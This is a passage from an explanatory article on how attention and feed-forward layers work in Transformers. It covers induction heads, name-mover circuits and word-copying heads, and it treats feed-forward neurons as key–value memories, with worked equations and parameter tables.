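# What attention layers and feed-forward layers do in Transformers: the copying view and the key–value memory view

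## The residual stream and the two kinds of layer that write to it

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly every large language model now in use is one, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. Interpretability researchers, who study a trained network's internals to find out how it produces its outputs, often say that attention layers copy information from the prompt and feed-forward layers store what the model learned in training.

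Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give roughly this account in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that attention "primarily" routes and combines information across positions, and that feed-forward layers "often" transform features and retrieve facts. These hedges matter because part of the account follows from a Transformer's architecture and part is an empirical claim about what training does.

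### From text to vectors and back

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A language model then looks up the vector for each input token in an embedding matrix, W_E, which holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. The length of these vectors, d, is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 7,168 in Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

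A ten-token prompt therefore becomes ten vectors, one per position. Every layer computes an update for each position and adds it to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and layers can affect one another only by adding to it and taking input from it.

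After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding at the start. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most newer models add position information to the attention computation instead of to the residual stream.

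Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers. Its logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token, so the best it can do is predict the next token from how often each token follows the current one in the training text. For example, it can predict "Obama" after "Barack". Any better prediction has to come from what the layers add.

### The block equations

One attention layer and one feed-forward layer together make a block. If x is the residual stream going in, the block computes

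x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

and passes x″ to the next block. Since each step only adds, the stream at the end is a plain sum: the original embedding, plus the output of every attention layer, plus the output of every feed-forward layer. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 blocks, that makes 25 terms. The unembedding is linear, so the score for any candidate next token splits into the same 25 contributions. Most of the methods in this field depend on that fact.

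Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, the model normalises the vector by shifting it and rescaling it to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in this step except the rescaling folds into the neighbouring weights. This leaves one scale factor per position, which depends on the prompt. If that factor is held at its value for a given prompt, the contributions add up exactly.

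The stream is also crowded. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-block model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what they read.

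Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. According to SGLang's technical walkthrough *Kimi K3*, each layer's input in that model is a weighted mixture of the embedding, saved summaries of earlier groups of blocks, and the running sum within the current group. DeepSeek V4 instead widens the residual path, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. GPT-2 and most of the models that interpretability researchers have analyzed follow the two equations above.

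### What an attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 of them per block in the smallest GPT-2. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, an attention key and an attention value. Each is a short vector, of length d_head = 64 in GPT-2, and each comes from its own learned matrix: W_Q, W_K and W_V. The head then compares the query at the current position i with the attention key at every position j up to and including i, and a softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one:

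Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head)

These weights are the attention pattern. The head takes the weighted sum of the attention values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back to length d:

headᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Textbooks usually describe the head outputs as stacked end to end and multiplied by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is the same calculation.

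Their more useful step was to regroup the matrices. The query and key matrices only ever act together, and so do the value and output matrices, so each pair collapses into a single d × d matrix:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which gives the score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d_head

W_OV = W_O W_V, which gives the output headᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The first matrix defines the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second defines the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. For example, a head might attend from "of" back to "Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The QK circuit determines that the head attends to "Needle", and the OV circuit determines which parts of the vector at "Needle" the head writes into the vector at "of".

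For a fixed attention pattern, a head's output is a linear function of the source vectors. In GPT-2 the matrix W_OV is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64, so a head can move at most 64 independent numbers from any one position.

Newer designs also depart from standard attention. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 blocks, attention stores the whole history in a fixed-size matrix, which it updates at every token, instead of keeping a separate entry for each earlier token. Information still travels from earlier positions to later ones, but there is no explicit list of weights over past tokens to inspect.

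### What a feed-forward layer computes

The feed-forward layer is simpler. It multiplies the vector at one position by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by an output matrix:

feed-forward(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The b terms are learned constants. In the classic design, W_in expands the vector from d entries to 4d, and W_out reduces it back to d. For σ, the original Transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother variant.

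Each of the 4d intermediate entries is a neuron. Leaving out the constants, the same formula written neuron by neuron is

feed-forward(x) = Σₙ σ(aₙ · x) cₙ

where aₙ is neuron n's row of W_in and cₙ its column of W_out. A neuron measures how well the residual stream matches one fixed vector and adds another fixed vector in proportion. The memory view starts from this form, and calls the two vectors a stored key and a stored value.

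Most recent models use a gated version, such as the SwiGLU layers of Llama 3, with a third matrix:

feed-forward(x) = W_out (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A neuron's strength is now the product of two matches against the residual stream, only one of which passes through σ. When its gate is open, a neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, depending on the sign of the other match.

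Many of the largest models replace the single feed-forward network with a mixture of experts, which consists of many such networks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts in nearly every block and runs 16 of them per token, plus two that are always on.

### What the equations settle, and what they leave open

Only the attention formula includes a second position, j, while the feed-forward formula contains a single x. Without attention layers, the prediction after "The Space Needle is in the city of" would therefore depend only on the word "of" and its place in the sentence. It follows from the formulas alone that when a model answers "Seattle", some attention head must have carried information about the landmark forward to the last position.

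The equations don't determine where the link between the Space Needle and Seattle is stored. A feed-forward layer might add it at "Needle", before attention carries it forward, or at "of", after attention has delivered the name. Or the attention layer itself might store the link, since its learned matrix W_OV could turn a vector meaning "Space Needle" into one that favours "Seattle".

Attention layers may also store learned knowledge. Elhage and colleagues trained small models with attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In one of them, when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text and the current token was "K", the model raised the score of "nes" as the next token, on the way to spelling Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament. The model must have stored this knowledge in its attention weights or its embeddings. Feed-forward layers, in turn, can use information from the prompt. A feed-forward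 layer processes one position at a time, but by the middle of the network the vector at that position contains what earlier attention heads have brought in from the prompt.

### Where the parameters are

People often support the memory view by pointing to the size of the feed-forward layers. In the classic block, the four attention matrices have d² entries each, counting all heads together, and the two feed-forward matrices have 4d² each. The feed-forward layer therefore has 8d² of the block's 12d² parameters, or two thirds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists 84,934,656 parameters for the smallest GPT-2, which is exactly 12 blocks of 12 × 768² parameters, leaving out embeddings and small terms such as the constants.

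Later designs give the feed-forward layers a larger share of the parameters. Gating adds a third feed-forward matrix, and grouped-query attention shrinks the attention layers by having several heads share keys and values. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives the dimensions of an ordinary one-billion-parameter model with both changes, and the model's feed-forward share works out at 83%. With a mixture of experts, the attention share falls almost to zero, as the breakdown in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows.

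| Model | Attention | Feed-forward | Feed-forward share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 28.3 million | 56.6 million | 67% |
| One-billion-parameter model, gated, no experts | 106 million | 510 million | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixture of experts | 0.96 billion | 114.71 billion | 99% |

Kimi K3 is more than twenty times larger than gpt-oss-120b, but its parameters are distributed in much the same way. Calculated from the dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the routed experts alone account for about 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

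The 99% overstates how lopsided the computation is, because the router leaves most experts unused for any given token. Gpt-oss-120b uses 5.13 billion parameters per token. Subtracting attention and the unembedding leaves about 3.6 billion in the feed-forward layers, which is roughly 79% of the parameters used inside the blocks and close to the share for the ordinary model in the table.

Size is weak evidence about storage, because it shows where many facts could fit but not which facts are where. The attention layers of gpt-oss-120b are small next to its experts, but they hold eleven times as many parameters as all the blocks of the smallest GPT-2. A few recent models also keep parameters outside both kinds of layer. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 125 billion parameters in the core of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and another 51 billion in an n-gram embedding, a table of vectors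 for short runs of tokens.

### How researchers test what a layer does

To learn more than parameter counts can show, researchers intervene on a running model. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, to see how the model's predictions change. For example, they might set one head's output to zero on the Space Needle prompt and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" falls.

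Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", save one feed-forward layer's output at the last token of the landmark's name, and insert it at the matching place in a run on the same prompt about the Space Needle. If the answer moves from "Seattle" towards "Paris", that output carried information about which landmark was meant. Elhage and colleagues used a related method on their small models. They recorded every attention pattern in a first run and forced the same patterns in later runs, so they could change what the heads passed on without changing where they attended.

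We can also read a layer's output as vocabulary scores by multiplying it by W_U. If a head's output at "of" gives its highest score to "Seattle", the head pushes directly towards that answer. The idea grew out of the "logit lens", which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced and which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through a model. The scores reflect only direct effects. An early layer may matter mostly because later layers use its output, and its scores can then look like noise.

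All of these methods can show that a component matters for a given prompt, but researchers disagree about whether they can show that a fact is stored there.

### The two views

On the copying view, an attention head finds a relevant place earlier in the text and copies information from there to the current position. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

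On the memory view, a feed-forward layer stores associations that the model learned in training. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector that favours certain continuations. Zhang and colleagues trace this view to a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues.

The copying view and the key–value memory view began as proposals about different kinds of layer, and both can be true of the same model. Elhage and colleagues developed their account of copying in models without feed-forward layers, while Geva and colleagues wrote specifically about feed-forward layers.

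## The copying view: attention finds earlier text and repeats it

The copying view grew out of an attempt to read a Transformer's weights directly. Elhage and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of their models, partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and found that much of the remaining capacity went to copying. The strongest version of the view claims that a small circuit of attention heads can repeat any pattern in the prompt, including patterns that never occurred in training. It also claims that this circuit accounts for most of a model's ability to predict text better as the prompt gets longer.

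### One attention layer

In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, the logits for the token after position i are

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ

where tⱼ stands for the token at position j, written as a vector with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The first term is the bigram table of the model with no layers, which predicts "Obama" after "Barack". Each head then adds a table of its own. W_U W_OV W_E has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion entries in all, and each entry gives the effect of attending to one token on the score of another. A second table of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the score for attending from one token to another.

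Elhage and colleagues read the largest entries of these tables as "skip-trigrams", each made up of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that becomes more likely. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind". If the same head also handles "keep ... at bay", it will wrongly raise the scores of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" too, because neither table covers all three tokens at once. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors.

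Many of the largest entries were for copying. When a head attended to a token, it raised that token's score, and heads attended to a token mostly from places where it could plausibly come next. Some heads could also copy a word that was split into tokens differently the second time. For example, a tokenizer may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the score of "alph".

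Copying of this kind still depends on statistics from training. In the text "Aunt Sally called. Aunt", a head in a one-layer model can attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because names often follow "Aunt" in the training data. If the text also mentioned Bob or Mary, the head might attend to those names just as strongly, because the vector at "Sally" doesn't encode that "Aunt" came just before it.

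### The two-head induction circuit

A second attention layer makes that record possible. Treat the example as five tokens: "Aunt", "Sally", "called", the full stop, and "Aunt" again.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. In "Aunt Sally", it therefore writes information about "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". If a and s are the vectors for "Aunt" and "Sally", and P is this head's OV matrix, the residual stream at "Sally" becomes s + Pa.

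In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at the last "Aunt" and an attention key at every position. Its score for attending to "Sally" contains the term

aᵀ W_QK P a / √d_head

This term compares the current token with the token before "Sally". After training, the combined matrix W_QK P gives a high score when the two tokens are the same, whichever token that is. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output reaches the second head through its attention keys. Suppose the score is 6 at "Sally" and 0 at the other four positions. The attention weight on "Sally" is then

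e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4e⁰) = 403.4 / 407.4 ≈ 0.99

and each of the other positions gets about 0.0025.

In the last step, the induction head copies the token. Its OV circuit takes the vector at "Sally" and writes a vector at the final position that raises the logit of "Sally". If full attention would raise that logit by 5, an attention weight of 0.99 raises it by 4.95. This multiplies the probability of "Sally" by about 140 relative to any token whose logit has not changed.

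A score of 6 would be too low in a long prompt. With 1,000 other positions at 0, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.29, and the score has to reach about 11.5 to bring it back to 0.99. Longer contexts also make the circuit slower to learn. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that on a minimal copying task, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

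Elhage and colleagues tested the circuit on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. This is the best argument for treating induction as copying, because a table of learned word pairs could not produce the right continuation when the pairs are new in each prompt. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the heads attend to the first token of the text and do almost nothing.

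Real induction heads vary somewhat from this minimal design. After correcting a software bug, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in their model also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match more than one token of context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes another mechanism that GPT-2 seems to use. The first head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head moves one place forward from there.

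### The eigenvalue test for copying

The full OV table, M = W_U W_OV W_E, has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect by eye, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues as a single measure of whether a head copies. An eigenvector v of M satisfies Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted set of tokens, such as plural words with positive weights and singular words with negative ones. If λ is positive, attending to tokens in the set raises the scores of that same set. A copying head should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads.

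Elhage and colleagues used the same eigenvalue test to check whether heads match equal tokens. An induction head needs a QK circuit that gives high scores to equal tokens and an OV circuit that raises the logit of the token the head attends to. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both circuits.

The test can give a false positive. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

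M = [−1  2; −3  4]

whose eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Both are positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 (the top-left entry). The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so mostly positive eigenvalues show that tokens raise their own scores on average. They don't show that every token does.

The test also counts only repeated tokens as copying. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form. It seems reasonable to call that copying, even though the head doesn't repeat a word.

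### How much in-context learning the circuit explains

Olsson and colleagues made the larger claim that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning. They counted a head as an induction head if it matched and copied in this way on repeated sequences of random tokens. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference shows how much a longer context helps prediction in general, but it doesn't directly measure learning a task from a few worked examples, for which other heads may matter more.

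"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a bump. Models with one layer had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

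The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at finishing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. Heads in different layers may first begin to work together at this point in training, and induction may be only one of several abilities that result. To test the link more directly, they changed the architecture so that each attention key could include some of the key from the previous position, which replaces the work of a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that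 matching on the previous token is the bottleneck, at least in small models.

They also removed heads from trained models, one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They had no such results for their large models. Their own ratings of the evidence show how quickly the case weakens:

| Models | Evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Evidence that they account for most of it |
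|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Feed-forward layers weaken the evidence. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially the sum of the heads' contributions. In a model with feed-forward layers, some of it may come from what those layers do with the heads' output. Removing a head removes this combined effect too, so the loss of performance doesn't show how much the head did alone.

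### Induction in models with feed-forward layers

Later work has filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt. When all induction heads were set to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, reduced performance slightly or not at all. These models, which have feed-forward layers, therefore needed induction heads to do this task well, though the task is close to the one used to define those heads.

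In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task that a model cannot solve by memorising. Each token is a vector of random numbers. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector, and the model has to output a transformed copy of the vector right after that earlier one. Transformers that solved the task formed previous-token heads and induction heads just as their loss dropped sharply. Gonon and colleagues then froze the trained layers of one model and retrained only the input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, so the circuit was not specific to the random vectors. Models without attention did substantially worse on the original task with similar resources.

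The most direct evidence from a production model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a separate network to break the model's residual stream into "features", which are directions that researchers label by the text that activates them. They then calculated which pairs of features produced each attention score.

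Kamath and colleagues gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". They found both steps of the induction circuit. One group of heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where features for the name of an aunt or uncle became active. At the second "Aunt", another group attended to "Sally", partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", only inside the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

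This circuit is much messier than the two-head version. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and they think the number was high because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Several matches can also contribute to one score. When the aunt was called Mary Sue, the heads matched "Mary" with the token after "Mary" and, independently, one aunt's name with another.

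### Copying a name in GPT-2

Induction is only one way to choose what to copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", and across such sentences the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Plain induction doesn't help here, because the earlier "to" is followed by "the store".

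Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. At the end of the sentence, three "name-mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. To test whether these heads copy names in general, they took the vectors at many different names, passed them through each head's OV matrix, and read the result as vocabulary scores. For all three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

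The rest of the circuit steers the name movers away from "John". Some heads at the second "John" detect that the name is a repeat. Two of these are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John" as usual, but this circuit uses their output to tell where the first "John" was. Another group of heads carries this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John". The signal about position had more than twice the effect of the signal about the name itself. Attention heads can therefore move information about the position of a piece of text as well as the text itself.

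If this account is right and the model eliminates whichever name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors, and it did. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" a third time instead gave a rate of 0.4%.

The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but other results show that it is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, that preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to, the reverse of copying. The analysis did not cover the feed-forward layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The copying test also used vectors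 taken after the first feed-forward layer, so the name movers copy something that layer has already helped to produce.

### Copying words instead of tokens

An induction head, as Olsson and colleagues defined it, copies one token at a time. This works badly for translation, where a French word of four tokens may correspond to an English word of two. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They patched one head's output at a time, just before a repeated word such as "waxwing" (the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing"), and measured whether the model became more likely to produce the second token, "ax", one step later. A head that makes a token beyond the next one more likely is probably copying the whole word.

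They found such heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the top word-copying heads overlapped little with the top token-copying heads. The two kinds also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", the token-copying heads attend to the first token of the earlier "windowpane", while the word-copying heads attend to its last token, where the model has been able to combine the word's tokens.

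Feucht and colleagues then replaced the output of each group with its average. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Without the word-copying heads, it could repeat the nonsense lists but not do the other tasks. It could still copy English words in both cases, because either group of heads can copy them. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated exactly. When Llama-3-8b was given a short Python loop to copy under the same conditions, it wrote different code that did the same thing.

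The word-copying heads seem to move content that is independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt that asked the model to translate a Spanish word into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that asked it to translate a Japanese word into Chinese. The model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese.

The separation is less clean in Pythia-6.9b, where removing the token-copying heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues are not sure why. Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models, and they suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

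These results imply that copying is more useful, but also more dependent on the rest of the model, because the heads don't necessarily produce the meanings they copy. For a head to copy the meaning of "windowpane", an earlier layer must first have assembled it from "window", "p" and "ane".

### Matching by sound and by meaning

Olsson and colleagues had already seen inexact copying in a model with 13 billion parameters. One of its induction heads repeated random tokens, as other induction heads do, but also attended to the matching word in another language when the model translated a sentence. They proposed that such heads follow a looser version of the ordinary rule, in which the current token only has to resemble the earlier one, and the token the head promotes only has to resemble the one that came next. But they could not trace how the heads did this.

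In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool of the same name for inspecting attention heads on ordinary text, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a rhyming poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so this was not standard induction. The QK circuit matched loosely, pairing a feature for a line ending in an "ea" sound with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied literally, as it would in exact induction, taking a feature for a line break and producing a feature for writing one.

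Luger and colleagues found other heads that match opposites, related family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, and items in the same position in two lists. Exact matching was more common in early layers, and looser matching was more common in the middle of the model. These findings substantially extend the copying view, because they suggest that a simple operation can support sophisticated behaviour when the features it matches are sophisticated.

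Attention heads can also copy the answer to a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. Heads at the end of the prompt attended to the tokens of option B, where a "correct answer" feature was active, and copied the letter. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing this feature at one option and adding it at another. Copying explains how "B" reached the output but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct, a step the researchers could not trace in detail.

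Luger and colleagues then looked at one of these heads on ordinary text. The examples that activated it most strongly included a text-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head copied whatever earlier layers had marked as relevant. The marks were different features, nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general job, though they say they are not fully convinced.

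### Heads with several unrelated jobs

Another head in the same model is harder to fit into the copying view. Earlier research had found that it helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it has two other jobs. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, attention keys and outputs fell into three separate clusters, one for each job. Even this description is incomplete, because the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a cut-off that nothing in the earlier analysis had suggested.

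If a head can do several unrelated things, a label such as "induction head" or "name mover" may describe only what it does on the test the researcher chose. Researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, and name movers by their behaviour on a handful of sentence templates. Luger and colleagues say that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

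Defenders of the copying view can answer that their claim is about circuits, and that a head can take part in several. Linear algebra supports this answer, because a head in GPT-2 can write in up to 64 independent directions. It can use different directions for different jobs, and later layers can read each one separately. A neuron can write in only one direction, so if it has two jobs, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the line-width head uses different directions for different jobs.

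The answer leaves the account of the induction circuit intact, but it weakens some of the evidence for the larger claim. Ablating a head removes everything it does, so when in-context learning falls after an induction head is removed, some of the fall may come from losing the head's other functions.

Some heads also change the information they move. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "grand" (large). Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads turned features for "small" into features for "large". When they suppressed the "opposite" features that directed these heads' attention, the model produced French synonyms of "small" instead. They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Certain heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right, and wrote a feature for a plausible property. Other heads did so when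 the colour was wrong, and wrote a feature for a discordant statement. The actual colour of bananas isn't in the prompt, so these heads depend on learned knowledge. Some of that knowledge may be in their own QK circuits, or earlier feed-forward layers may have added it to the vector at "banana".

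## The memory view: feed-forward layers as stored keys and values

To judge whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku needs information that isn't in the prompt. On the memory view, most such information comes from the feed-forward layers, where each neuron is one entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights describe a pattern in the text, and its output weights hold what the model learned about texts with that pattern.

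The algebra behind this claim applies to any feed-forward layer, even an untrained one, so it doesn't show whether a trained layer's entries contain anything a person would recognise as a memory. To find out, researchers have examined and changed individual neurons.

### One neuron as one memory

With input weights kᵢ as the stored key and output weights vᵢ as the stored value, the neuron-by-neuron formula for a feed-forward layer becomes

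feed-forward(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ

The constant bᵢ sets how well x must match the stored key, and the nonlinear function f turns the result into a coefficient that scales the stored value. Training fixes kᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ, so only the coefficients depend on the prompt.

Take a residual stream with three entries and a layer with two neurons. Suppose the first entry is 1 when the text is about a building, the second when the current word is "in", and the third when it is "by". After "The Space Needle is in", the input is x = (1, 1, 0). Both neurons have a bias of −1, and f is ReLU:

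| Neuron | Stored key | Match x · k | After the bias | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first neuron fires, and the layer writes exactly v₁, which might favour the names of cities. After "The Space Needle was designed by", the input is (1, 0, 1). Only the second neuron fires, and the layer writes v₂, which might favour the names of architects. Without the bias, the second neuron would also fire in the first sentence, at half the strength of the first neuron, because both sentences are about a building.

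Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020; conference version 2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this formula is close to an older design called a neural memory, which also compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted sum of stored values. The only difference is that a neural memory uses a softmax for f, so its weights must add up to one. In the example, a softmax would return 0.73 v₁ + 0.27 v₂. The weights in a feed-forward layer need not add up to a fixed total, so the layer can retrieve nothing, or hundreds of memories at full strength.

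### What a gate changes

In a gated layer, each neuron also has a gate vector gᵢ:

feed-forward(x) = Σᵢ f(x · gᵢ) (x · kᵢ) vᵢ

*MemoryLLM* (2026) fits the gate into the memory view by keeping kᵢ as the stored key and treating the gate as amplifying or suppressing each memory. Other researchers put the stored key inside the nonlinear function instead, so there is no agreement on which of the two input vectors is the key.

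A gated neuron can subtract its stored value as well as add it. In a SwiGLU layer, f is the Swish function, z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a neuron's gate match is 3 and its key match is 2, its coefficient is 2.86 × 2 ≈ 5.7. If the gate match is −3 and the key match is still 2, the gate is nearly closed and the coefficient is about −0.3. If the gate match is 3 but the key match is −2, the coefficient is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its stored value as strongly as it added it in the first case. A neuron that promotes city names in one context can therefore demote them in another, and a researcher who collects only the texts with the highest coefficients will miss the demotion.

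Some gated neurons don't look much like memories. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons by the angles between their three weight vectors. One class, "depletion" neurons, removes from the residual stream the direction that opens the gate, whereas a memory should add something new.

### What the stored keys and values contain

Geva and colleagues proposed that each stored key detects a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents which tokens tend to follow that pattern. They tested this on a model with 16 blocks and 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each block has 4,096 neurons, so the model has 65,536 stored keys. They sampled 10 keys from each block, 160 in all.

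For each sampled key, the researchers computed the coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in natural language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the prefixes.

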